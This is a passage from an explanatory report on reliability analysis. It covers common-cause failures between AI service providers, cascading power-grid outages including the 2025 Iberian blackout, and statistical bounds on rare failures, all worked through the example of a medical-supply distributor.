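2. The internet connection breaks, and planning by hand fails.
3. Both providers have outages, and planning by hand fails.
4. The first provider has an outage, the second provider's key has expired, and planning by hand fails.

*Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) notes that small cut sets indicate where a system is vulnerable. The first set here contains a single event, and no backup protects against it. But the assessor also needs the probabilities, because one event that almost never happens may matter less than three that often happen together.

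When the minimal cut sets have small probabilities, adding those probabilities gives a good estimate of the probability of the top event. The estimate is slightly too high because a day on which two cut sets occur counts twice.

The first set would probably dominate the total. Under the invented figures for wrong outputs, with one dispatcher checking, 0.3 percent of plans were unusable but still went ahead, or about one a year. The rest of this calculation concerns the third set, where assuming independence can cause the largest error, but even the worst result below is much rarer than one a year.

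### Two independent providers

The calculation uses two assumed inputs. Each provider is unavailable for a whole planning window with probability 0.001, and planning by hand fails with probability 0.2. If all three failures are independent:

- Both providers are unavailable: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- Planning by hand also fails: 0.000001 × 0.2 = 0.0000002 per day
- Average interval: 1 ÷ 0.0000002 = 5,000,000 days, or about 13,700 years

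No delivery company has records that could support such a figure. It comes entirely from multiplying the separate fault probabilities, and the providers are far more likely to share a source of failure than the distributor is to be this safe.

### The beta factor

The beta factor, written β, divides each part's failure probability *Q* into a shared portion, β*Q*, and an independent portion, (1 − β)*Q*. Two identical parts fail together if the shared cause occurs, or if both happen to fail independently. The probability is therefore about

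β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]².

With a β of 0.1, meaning that a tenth of each provider's outages come from causes that also stop the other, the calculation becomes:

- Shared cause: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
- Coincidence: (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.00000081
- Both providers unavailable: 0.00010081
- Planning by hand also fails: 0.00010081 × 0.2 = about 0.00002 per day, or once in 136 years

The shared cause accounts for more than 99 percent of the result. Its term equals the coincidence term when β is about equal to *Q*, so even a β of 0.001 doubles the risk of losing both providers. The two controllers in London ran the same program and read the same sensors, so β was effectively 1 for the fault that stopped the generators.

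A fairly large β also reduces the benefit of more reliable parts. If both providers failed half as often, the distributor would lose both at once a quarter as often if their failures were independent, but only about half as often with β still at 0.1.

### The same shared cause and the staff

The calculation still assumes that the dispatchers plan equally well by hand whatever has happened to the providers. A network fault that stops both providers might also disable the telephones, the login service or the order list. Planning by hand might then fail with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2.

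An event tree is convenient for this because it starts with a first failure and traces what happens next. The probability at each branch can depend on the path that led to it. The table covers a million days with a β of 0.1, starting with the 1,000 days when the first provider is unavailable.

| What happens next | Days per million | Plan by 6 p.m.? |
|---|---|---|
| The second provider works | 899.19 | Yes |
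| A shared cause has stopped both, and planning by hand succeeds | 20 | Yes |
| A shared cause has stopped both, and planning by hand fails | 80 | No |
| Both have failed by coincidence, and planning by hand succeeds | 0.65 | Yes |
| Both have failed by coincidence, and planning by hand fails | 0.16 | No |

The probability that the distributor has no plan on a given day is about 0.00008, or about one day in 34 years. The next table shows the same calculation for other values of β.

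| β | Hand planning always fails with probability 0.2 | It fails with probability 0.8 after a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Once in 13,700 years | Once in 13,700 years |
| 0.01 | Once in 1,250 years | Once in 334 years |
| 0.05 | Once in 269 years | Once in 68 years |
| 0.1 | Once in 136 years | Once in 34 years |
| 0.2 | Once in 68 years | Once in 17 years |
| 0.3 | Once in 46 years | Once in 11 years |
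| 1 | Once in 14 years | Once in 3.4 years |

Once β is above about 0.01, the effect on the staff matters nearly as much as a fourfold change in β. It is also much easier to investigate, because an assessor can find out in an afternoon which of the dispatchers' tools work without the internet, whereas estimating β from shared outages would mean waiting decades.

If the distributor has a failure once in 34 years on average, the chance of at least one is about 3 percent in any year and 25 percent over ten years, so the first could come well before 34 years have passed.

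### Checking the outage probability

The assumed 0.001 is not the same as a provider's published downtime. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the providers' figures for the 90 days to early September 2026. OpenAI reported 99.94 percent availability for its APIs and Anthropic 99.5 percent, equivalent to 1.3 and 10.8 hours without service. A single ten-hour outage could cover an entire four-hour planning window, which ten separate one-hour outages would not do.

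If outages start at random times of day, a six-hour outage has a 2/24, or 1 in 12, chance of covering all of a given four-hour window. A 0.001 daily probability of such an overlap therefore corresponds to one six-hour outage about every 83 days. Based on the published figures, that rate looks too high for OpenAI's APIs but possible for Anthropic's.

The published figures can understate how long customers were affected. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) explains that operators such as OpenAI count a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 minutes. OpenAI's 1.3 hours could thus represent more than four hours of partial outage. On 23 July, within the same 90 days, OpenAI recorded trouble for some API customers over almost seven hours. A distributor among those customers would have had much lower availability that quarter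 than 99.94 percent, so its own log of failed requests is the better source for *Q*.

### Estimating beta from outage records

If two providers have a similar number of outages, a first estimate of β is the number of shared outages divided by the number at each provider. For example, if each had twenty outages and two were shared, the estimate would be 0.1. The assessor should count only outages long enough to threaten the planning window, because a five-minute outage may have different causes from a five-hour one.

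Chu and colleagues counted days with outages at eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, using the companies' own records up to August 2024. They report no correlation between services from different providers, and suggest that customers could use one provider as a backup for another. Claude had outages on 29 of 418 days, and ChatGPT on 11.2 percent of the days in its longer record. As a rough estimate, if the two services failed independently, about 3.2 of Claude's 29 outage days would also have had a ChatGPT outage.

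| Pair | Days with outages at both | Expected by chance | First estimate of β | Estimate after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | 7 | 3.2 | 7/29 = 0.24 | 0.13 |
| OpenAI API and Anthropic API | 1 | 1.8 | 1/25 = 0.04 | 0 |

The assessor has to subtract the chance overlaps because the formula already includes them in its second term. The records for the two APIs, which are closer to what the distributor would use, support Chu and colleagues' conclusion. The result for ChatGPT and Claude is less clear. Outages at both companies were more common on weekdays, and if they had all occurred on weekdays, chance would produce about 4.5 shared days instead of 3.2. Seven or more shared days would then occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. Chu and colleagues also compared many pairs of services, so one pair was likely to stand out by chance.

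Two services from the same company often fail on the same day. OpenAI's API had an outage on 49 percent of the days when ChatGPT had one. For any two of Anthropic's three services, the figure was above 80 percent. A distributor that used a company's chatbot as the backup for the same company's API would need to assume a β several times higher than 0.1.

These records end two years before Anthropic and SpaceXAI shared sites in Memphis, so a low β from 2024 is weak evidence that β is low for that pair now.

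A larger and more recent source is the outage registry described in *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), which covers 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. In that period of almost 16,000 hours, it records 838 hours of disruption for Anthropic and 887 for OpenAI, counting only disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours. If the two companies' disruptions were independent, they would still have overlapped for about 47 hours, so finding 40 shared hours in the registry would not be evidence of a shared cause. Wu does not report the actual overlap between the two companies but has released the data needed to count it.

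The first step is to clean the records. Wu reduced 8,189 raw reports to 5,868 incidents by removing duplicates, including 35 consecutive hourly tickets that the Chinese provider Moonshot had opened for one outage. Counting those tickets as 35 outages would make the provider appear less reliable than it was, and could make one shared outage look like many.

### Why shared dates can mislead

Two outages on the same date may be unrelated. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages on 3 September 2026, so a spreadsheet of dates would record a joint failure for every pair, although OpenAI blamed its own routing error. Notebookcheck found that much of the coverage blamed Microsoft's cloud region in the eastern United States, although Microsoft's official history listed no incident there that day.

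One such date can halve the estimated frequency. Suppose the distributor's log has 20 outages for each provider and two shared dates, one of them 3 September. β is 0.1 if both were shared failures, but 0.05 if 3 September was a coincidence, which changes the estimate from once in 34 years to once in 68. The assessor should calculate both. Even when the count is undisputed, β remains uncertain, because one shared outage in 20 is compatible with values from about 0.001 to 0.25.

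Failures on different dates can also share a cause, as when two providers install the same defective driver a week apart. Those failures would not have harmed the distributor, but next time both providers might install a defective driver on the same morning. Failures on the same date may reflect a cascade, as when one provider's customers move to another and overload it. A cascade isn't strictly a common cause, but the distributor still loses both providers. The assessor should include it in the probability that the second fails after the first, even if the providers share no equipment.

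The cause of each outage is therefore the best evidence of whether two providers could fail together, whether or not the other provider failed that day. OpenAI's problems on 23 July began with network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which could have affected a rival that used the same one. Its outage two days later came from its own configuration update, which would not have affected a rival.

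Wu found that 95 percent of vendors' status reports gave no root cause. Among developer disruptions with a stated cause, 27 percent came from an upstream cloud provider, 20 percent from deployments or configuration changes, 19 percent from overload, 15 percent from software bugs and 14 percent from network routing. The upstream share is not a good estimate of β, because an upstream failure affects both providers only if they use the same part of the same cloud. Overloads could also coincide on busy days. Companies may be more willing to name a supplier's mistake than their own, which would inflate the 27 percent.

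Studies from inside Microsoft don't settle the proportion either. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the primary cause of incidents in the company's language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 severe incidents and found that about 60 percent were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The two studies may have distinguished infrastructure from software differently. The distinction affects the probability of a combined fault because rival services are more likely to share a cloud region than an inference engine, unless they use the same open-source engine.

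### Scores and larger groups

When there are too few failure records to calculate β, engineers sometimes estimate it from a checklist. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applies one such method to digital control systems in nuclear plants. The analyst grades eight aspects of the system from A, the worst, to E, the best. Each grade is worth some number of points, and β is the total divided by 51,000. All As give 15,300 points and a β of 0.3, all Cs give a β of 0.017, and all Es give a β of 0.001.

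This makes the assessor's judgement easier to examine, but it is still a judgement, and nobody designed the points for AI providers. The range of 0.001 to 0.3 is useful for varying β in a calculation, but two providers that ran all their models at one site could have a β well above 0.3.

The beta-factor model also works poorly for more than two parts, because it assumes that a shared cause stops all of them. With a β of 0.1, adding a third provider would reduce the probability of losing every provider by less than 1 percent. That estimate would be right if all three depended on one network company, but too pessimistic if the third used a different one.

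More detailed models allow for causes that stop only some parts. PTC's software documentation, *Common Cause Analysis*, shows how to add these causes to a fault tree by replacing each part's failure with an OR gate. For the first of three providers, the gate would have four inputs: a failure of that provider alone, a cause shared with the second, a cause shared with the third, and a cause that stops all three. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* describes a widely used way to estimate the probabilities of shared failures from the ratio of shared to independent failures in past records. Nuclear plants have a common database for this, but AI customers have at most a few years of status pages, so the simpler model is usually good enough for two providers.

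### Bayesian networks and time-dependent models

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. It can do everything a standard fault tree does, and is better when one condition affects many parts or when the assessor wants to update the estimate with new information.

In the example with a β of 0.1, there is a 10 percent chance that a shared cause is responsible when the first provider stops, so the probability that planning by hand would fail rises from 20 to 26 percent. If the second provider has stopped too, a shared cause is 99 percent likely, and the probability of that failure rises to about 80 percent. A supervisor who knew this would check the telephones and the order list as soon as the second provider failed.

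A network can also include conditions that are not faults. In the earlier example of two providers that fail mostly on exceptionally busy days, the β estimated from outage records would be about 0.025, even though neither provider affects the other and they share no equipment. Including "busy day" as a cause would show that the risk is low on most days and much higher on a few. However, a network can require many probabilities. An item with ten direct causes, each present or absent, needs one for each of 1,024 combinations.

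Neither a standard fault tree nor a simple Bayesian network represents time well. The assumption about whole planning windows leaves out an outage from 2 p.m. to 5.50 p.m., after which a provider would probably be too late to help. It also reduces the supervisor's decision to a fixed probability of 0.2.

Suppose a shared outage starts at 2 p.m., such outages last two hours on average, and the chance of one ending in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. If the outage is still going at 3 p.m., the probability that it lasts past 5.30 p.m. is e^(−2.5/2), or 29 percent. We assume that a provider that recovers by then still has time to produce a plan.

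- A supervisor who simply waits has a 29 percent chance of ending up with no plan.
- If the dispatchers start planning by hand while the software keeps trying, the chance is 0.29 × 0.2, or about 6 percent.
- If the shared cause has also disabled their tools, it is 0.29 × 0.8, or about 23 percent.

The timing of tests also affects how often spares with latent faults are broken at the same time. Suppose two spare parts each break unnoticed once in 1,000 days on average, and staff test both every 30 days. Each is then broken 1.5 percent of the time on average. If staff test them on the same day, both are broken together 0.03 percent of the time. This is higher than the 0.0225 percent given by multiplying the two averages, because both parts are most likely to be broken just before the test. Testing one part halfway between the other's tests reduces the figure to about 0.019 percent, with no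 extra work.

For more complicated sequences, an analyst can run a simulation thousands of times and count the failures. This is worthwhile when the order of events or the length of repairs changes the outcome. If the main uncertainty is whether β is 0.01 or 0.2, a simulation will make the result look more precise without reducing that uncertainty.

### Maintenance, double counting and human actions

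Assessors often calculate risk as if every part of the system were in service. Suppose the distributor can't use its second provider on five days a year, because of contract changes or software updates. On each of those days, the chance of having no plan is 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Including those days changes the independent estimate from once in 13,700 years to once in about 930. With a β of 0.1, they add only about 12 percent to the risk, because the shared cause already accounts for most of it. In both cases, the risk on those five days is much higher than the yearly average, so the assessor should calculate it separately.

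Counting one shared event as two independent ones can make the risk look far too low. Suppose the depot's internet connection is down for a whole window with probability 0.001, in addition to the providers' own outages. Each provider is then unreachable with probability of about 0.002. The connection alone cuts off both with probability 0.001, which is 250 times the 0.000004 an analyst would get by multiplying the two providers' figures. Working out the minimal cut sets before putting in numbers prevents this mistake.

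The opposite mistake is to count a shared cause twice, once in β and once as a separate event in the tree. This is easy to do because the distributor's own log of failed requests includes days when the depot's connection broke, whereas the providers' status pages do not. If β comes from the log, the analyst must remove those days or leave the connection out of the tree. Treating too many parts as one vulnerable group can also make the estimate too high. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has warned that uncertainty about how to choose these groups can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure.

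Analysts can perhaps most easily assume independence without noticing when they model human actions. A tree might include three actions after an outage: the supervisor recognises it, the supervisor orders manual planning in time, and the dispatchers finish the plan. Suppose each action fails one time in ten, and any one failure makes the distributor fail. If the failures are independent, the distributor fails 27 percent of the time. If the same confusing status page or staff shortage causes all three failures, it fails only 10 percent of the time, so assuming independence overstates the risk here.

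Multiplying probabilities becomes dangerous when a fault tree includes people as backups for one another. If the first supervisor has a 10 percent chance of making a mistake and the second would catch nine in ten of those mistakes, multiplying gives a combined risk of 1 percent. But if both are watching the same status page and the second misses half of the first one's mistakes, the risk is 5 percent. The assessor can ask what the second supervisor would know that the first did not, and use the second supervisor's miss rate from a drill in which both had the same misleading information.

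## Estimating how far a failure will spread

A fault tree estimates how often the medical-supply distributor will have no plan, but it doesn't distinguish small failures from large ones. An electricity company or a cloud provider also needs to know how large a failure will become once it starts. A single tripped power line usually affects nobody, but occasionally it leads to a national blackout.

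### The branching model

The simplest model compares failures to parents and children. Each failure causes λ (lambda) further failures on average, each of those causes λ more, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

That gives 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. The same small increase in λ adds far more failures when λ is already close to 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can continue until few parts are left to fail.

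The average size can be a poor description of a typical cascade. Suppose each failure directly causes an average of λ = 0.9 others, and that this number follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for random counts. About 41 percent of cascades then end with the first failure, and a few very large ones bring the average up to 10 failures.

### Estimating lambda from outage records

In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (2017), Dobson, Carrington and colleagues estimated λ from 14 years of records at a large North American utility, covering 10,942 automatic line outages. They sorted the outages into cascades using only the starting times. A gap of an hour or more starts a new cascade, and within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation.

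For example, suppose lines trip at 2.00, 2.00, 2.07, 2.20 and 4.00 p.m. The first four outages form one cascade with three generations, and the fifth is a cascade of its own. The outages at 2.07 and 2.20 are children, and all five are potential parents, so λ is 2/5, or 0.4.

At the utility, λ was 0.28, so a cascade averaged about 1.4 outages, including the initial one. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84 percent ended with the first generation. An analyst has to include these short cascades, because counting only the memorable ones would make the estimate of λ much too high.

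This method can't show that one outage caused another. If lightning strikes two lines ten minutes apart, the outages count as parent and child. λ was 0.55 in cascades that included a weather-related outage and 0.13 in the others, but Dobson and colleagues warn that storms also cause more independent outages. The labelling probably exaggerates the difference too, because a single weather-related outage puts a cascade in the first group, and a long cascade is more likely to include one.

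### Why lambda changes

When a power line trips, its power moves to other lines, which may trip too if they are nearly full. The same grid can therefore have a low λ at 4 a.m. and a higher one at 5 p.m. Similarly, a cloud service can survive losing a server at night but not at peak load.

Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, analysed the same utility's outages by time of day. Cascades of ten or more generations made up about 1 percent of all cascades in the peak hours, from 3 p.m. to 8 p.m., and 0.4 percent at other hours. During storms they made up 3.7 percent.

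Cascades also became more likely to continue the longer they went on. In Dobson's fit to the records, the chance of a further generation is about 17 percent after the first, 38 percent after the second and 52 percent after the third. If λ stayed at its average of 0.28 throughout, at most about one cascade in 80,000 would reach a tenth generation, but on the fitted curve about one in 200 does. The branching model with a constant λ therefore estimates the average size of a cascade reasonably well but is a poor guide to the size of the largest cascades.

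λ can also be too low because the analyst has counted only one type of failure. Suppose each power failure directly causes 0.5 further power failures and 0.3 communication failures, and each communication failure causes 0.5 of its own type and 0.3 power failures. Counting only the power failures that other power failures cause gives an expected total of 2. Counting both types gives a combined λ of 0.8 and a total of 5. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) found the same effect in simulated blackouts, where the grid looked closer to runaway failure once the model included the links between types of outage.

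### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled this mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. In their model, each power station supplies one communication server, and that server controls the station. A station or server works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest working group in its own network.

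Suppose there are six stations in a row, numbered 1 to 6, each with a line to the next, and six servers, also numbered 1 to 6. Server 1 is linked to servers 2, 3 and 4, and server 3 is also linked to servers 5 and 6. Then station 2 fails.

| Round | What stops | Reason | Pairs still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Station 2, then server 2 | The original fault | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 1 | Station 1, then server 1 | Station 1's only line went to station 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
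| 2 | Server 4, then station 4 | Server 4's only link went to server 1 | 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | Station 3, then server 3 | Station 3's lines went to stations 2 and 4 | 5, 6 |
| 4 | Servers 5 and 6, then stations 5 and 6 | Server 3 was their only connection | None |

If the stations had not needed the servers, only stations 1 and 2 would have stopped. If staff had been able to run station 4 by hand, the cascade would have ended in round 2 with four stations and three servers still working.

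In very large random networks, Buldyrev and colleagues found that this dependence makes collapse both easier and more sudden. Suppose each node, meaning a station or server, has four links on average. In a single network, the large connected group shrinks gradually as nodes fail at random, and disappears once 75 percent have failed. Two interdependent networks collapse after losing 39 percent. At that point, the share of the original pairs of interdependent nodes that still work drops abruptly from about 31 percent to almost none.

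The collapse may also come with little warning. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo et al., 2010) reviews simulations in which the number of working nodes stayed almost level for many rounds and then dropped to zero. Operators who saw that plateau might think the worst had passed. Collapse was abrupt when 80 percent of the nodes in each network depended on the other network, but gradual when only 10 percent did. Backup power for servers is one way to reduce this dependence.

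These results depend on strong assumptions. The basic model connects nodes at random, gives each exactly one partner and shuts down any node outside the largest group. In practice, a town with its own generator may keep its lights on after losing its connection to the grid, and a server with a battery may outlast a short power cut. The model also leaves out loads, repairs and timing. Havlin and colleagues illustrate it with a map of Italy, where a blackout in 2003 affected the whole country. They assigned each server to the nearest power station, so the map shows how such a cascade could happen but doesn't establish which station each server depended on.

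### Calculating electrical flows

A bigger problem is that a connection doesn't guarantee a supply. Suppose three parallel lines carry 400 megawatts to a city, and each can carry up to 250. Power divides among them in inverse proportion to their reactance (their opposition to alternating current), so if the reactances are 1, 1 and 2, the lines carry 160, 160 and 80 megawatts.

Now one of the first two lines fails. On a connection map, the city still has two routes, and together they could carry 500 megawatts. But the power divides two to one, so 267 megawatts flow through a line built for 250. When that line trips, all 400 megawatts shift to the last line, which also trips, and the city loses power.

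In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared measures based on a grid's connection map with the size of the blackout in a model that calculates electrical flows. They removed up to ten nodes, such as substations, from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid, choosing some at random and others for their importance.

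The flow model removes the failed part, recalculates the flow on every line, finds which overloaded line will trip next and repeats the calculation without that line. If the grid splits into islands, the model adjusts or shuts down generators in each one and then cuts off customers until supply matches demand. The size of the blackout is the total demand cut.

The two approaches showed some of the same broad trends, but in individual cases the correlation between blackout size and lost connections to generators was only 0.48 (1 would be a perfect match), and for random failures it was 0.21. Many disturbances in which the average node lost less than a tenth of its connections to generators still produced very large blackouts. Losing the ten most heavily loaded nodes blacked out 72 percent of demand on average, compared with 20 percent for ten random nodes and 5 percent for the ten least loaded.

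Hines and colleagues compared one model with another, not with real blackouts, and did not test interdependent networks. But the criticism also applies to Buldyrev and colleagues' model, because it too treats a connected station as a working one. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph that is not the Actual Grid Topology* (2015) describes a graph in which neighbours are parts whose outages tend to follow each other, though they may be far apart on the grid.

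### Why very large blackouts are not rare enough

Blackouts vary enormously in size, and their sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that frequency falls slowly as size increases. If the sizes followed a bell curve, a blackout a thousand times larger than an ordinary one would practically never happen. Analysts describe the tail by its slope, α. Blackouts at least ten times as large are 10^α times rarer, so with a slope of 1 they are ten times rarer.

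*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found a slope of about 1 in North American records from 1984 to 2002. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) cites studies that also found heavy tails in New Zealand, China, Norway and Europe. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) found slopes from 0.73 to 1.47 in local networks at five US utilities.

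The forecast depends heavily on the slope. One of the five utilities had 35 events a year that cost its customers at least as much as a 27-second power cut for everyone, and its slope was 0.75. The table shows the forecasts for larger events with that slope and with 1.47, the slope at a mainly urban utility.

| Average time without power per customer, at least | Slope 0.75 | Slope 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
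| 27 seconds | 35 times a year | 35 times a year |
| 4.5 minutes | 6 times a year | 1.2 times a year |
| 45 minutes | 1.1 times a year | Once in 25 years |
| 7.4 hours | Once in 5 years | Once in 730 years |

If the slope is 1 or less, the average size of a large event never settles as records accumulate, at least until they include the largest physically possible blackout. Each longer record is likely to contain a new event large enough to raise the average. Ahmad and Dobson therefore recommend reporting how often large events happen, together with the slope or the average logarithm of their cost. Four of the five utilities would need at least 100 times as many events to estimate the ordinary average as precisely as the average logarithm.

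Extending the slope beyond the largest recorded event is risky, but assuming nothing larger can happen is probably worse. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) argues that the largest possible blackout is unlikely to be in the records. But *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found that a straight-line tail did not fit the whole range of European events. An analyst should therefore fit the line only to the large events and check the fit.

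A heavy tail doesn't prove that cascades caused the largest events. Many of the largest events in Ahmad and Dobson's data came from extreme weather, which can break hundreds of lines separately. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers another explanation, that blackout sizes vary so much because city sizes do. If that is right, stopping cascades early would make large blackouts less frequent, but the few that remained could still be enormous.

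### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. A panel of 49 experts published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. The blackout is a good test of the models because it was a new kind of failure. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, it was the first blackout on the continental grid in which generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose.

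The mechanism involved reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. If the voltage rose too far, protective equipment disconnected a plant, which then stopped absorbing reactive power altogether, and this raised the voltage further.

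The grid became more vulnerable in the half hour before the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that operators calmed two episodes of oscillation by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. In the final minute, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and the voltage rose again.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, gives the timing of the blackout in Spain and Portugal. After 355 megawatts of generation disconnected near Granada, another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed within two seconds by 928 megawatts across several provinces. Within 24 seconds of the first disconnection, Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. The three groups of plants had been producing a total of 2,010 megawatts, but the blackout cut off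 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation.

The branching model describes the acceleration well, since each loss made the next more likely. But the continental grid had no earlier cascades of this kind from which to estimate λ. Dobson's one-minute rule would also have put all these disconnections in a single generation, as if nothing had spread.

A connection map would have been misleading because it would have shown the grid getting stronger as lines were reconnected, when reconnecting them helped to raise the voltage. Interdependence mattered more afterwards, when failed telephone systems at local grid companies and generators slowed the restoration.

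The flow model that Hines and colleagues used would also have failed to capture the mechanism, because it represents overloaded lines but not changes in voltage. The Spanish lines had become less loaded, which itself raised the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), since updated to use the final report, therefore modelled voltages, controls and protective equipment on an artificial grid with 2,000 nodes.

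In the main simulation, the first plant disconnected after 15 seconds, and the affected area separated from the rest of the grid four seconds later. Nothing disconnected when the plants did not reduce their output, and no large plant disconnected when the plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage. Before the simulated collapse, a faster screening method checked 74 events. It flagged all 33 that would have caused further plants to disconnect, along with 11 that were safe.

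This is good evidence that the mechanism can produce such a collapse, but weaker evidence that anyone would have predicted it. Albustami and Taha knew what had happened and chose many of the simulation's conditions to match it. Even so, the simulated voltage rose more slowly than the real one, and a different plant disconnected first. The panel's static models also reproduced only 3 to 4 kilovolts of a 16 to 17 kilovolt rise at Granada.

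The choice of model affects which remedy an analyst recommends. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to control reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More heavy spinning machines, which slow changes in frequency and which an analyst worried about a shortage of generation might recommend, would not have kept Spain in step with the rest of Europe. Automatic disconnection of customers worked as designed, but its designers had planned for low frequency, and reducing demand tends to raise the voltage.

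Some of the sequence of events in the Spain and Portugal grid incident may never be known. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the final report as saying that the owners of some plants had no fault recordings. Some clocks also differed by too much to establish the order of events.

### Which model to use, and the data it needs

The right model depends on what the operator has to decide.

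| Decision | Suitable model | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How many repair crews to have ready on ordinary days | Branching model | Starting times of all incidents, large and small, with load and weather |
| Which servers and stations need backup power or manual control | Interdependent networks | Which parts need each other, and how long each can run alone |
| Whether the grid can lose a line at the evening peak | Electrical flows and overloads | Demand, generation, and the reactance and limit of each line |
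| Whether a voltage rise could disconnect many sites | Voltages over time, with protection settings | Voltage inside each site, disconnection limits and delays, and control settings |
| How much money to reserve for a very bad year | Heavy-tailed distribution | A long record of event sizes that includes the worst |

A large AI provider could estimate λ from its own incidents, but it would need many of them. Dobson calculated that estimating the probability of a long cascade to within a factor of 1.5 takes about 1,000 cascades, which the utility would need about two years to collect. The provider would also have to choose time gaps that suit its systems. In Virginia in July 2026, two waves of data-centre demand left the grid 43 seconds apart, so the one-minute rule would count them as one generation. If PJM is right that the first wave caused the second, then with a shorter gap 1,099 of the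 4,069 megawatts would count as children, and λ would be 0.27. One event is far too little for a reliable estimate, but a provider with synchronised clocks at all its sites could build up a useful record.

For voltage, the grid company has the network model, but only the provider may know when its batteries take over and when its sites reconnect. If a setting is missing, the grid company should not assume that the site will stay connected. Albustami and Taha's method puts such a site in an "insufficient data" class rather than classifying it as safe.

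The medical-supply distributor has too few outages to estimate λ and doesn't need to. It mainly needs to know whether trouble at one AI provider would reach the other, which it can ask its suppliers. Public records could help with its own electricity supply. *Extracting resilience events from utility outage data* (2025) describes a way to group outages by time and place, and tests it on public records from Massachusetts. If a similar record exists for the depot's area, the distributor could find out how often the depot loses power alone and how often the whole district does. In a district-wide outage, the depot's generator may have to run for longer, and neighbours with generators will be ordering fuel too.

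## Bounding the probability of events too rare to count

Suppose that in five years, or 1,826 planning windows, the medical-supply distributor has never been without a plan to release by 6 p.m. That doesn't prove it never will be, but it does limit how likely such a failure can be. If each window fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* windows in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

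*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3 divided by *n*, because a higher probability would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. The distributor's bound after 1,826 days without a failure is 3/1,826, or about 1 in 609 a day, so its clean record can't rule out an average of one failure every 20 months.

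The distributor would need about 30,000 failure-free windows, or 82 years of daily use, to show that its failure rate is below one in 10,000 windows. Even if the true rate were half that, it would have only a 22 percent chance of completing all 30,000 windows without a failure. A single failure would lengthen the test to about 47,400 windows, or 130 years.

Pooling distributors' records helps less when the distributors share AI providers. If 82 distributors each had a clean year, they would have about 30,000 daily windows between them. But if they all used the same two providers, one outage could stop them all on the same day. The pooled record would contain only 365 days' experience of those providers, which would bound the daily probability of any provider fault at 1 in 122.

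### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers met this problem in a more extreme form when they put software in control of aircraft. A common requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a flight of up to ten hours. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a system that just met this requirement over ten hours would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure among them would still take an average of 114 years.

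Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the required testing enough. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and projected how fast each would improve as programmers removed its bugs. One program needed 23 bugs removed to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similarly diminishing returns in test records from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk.

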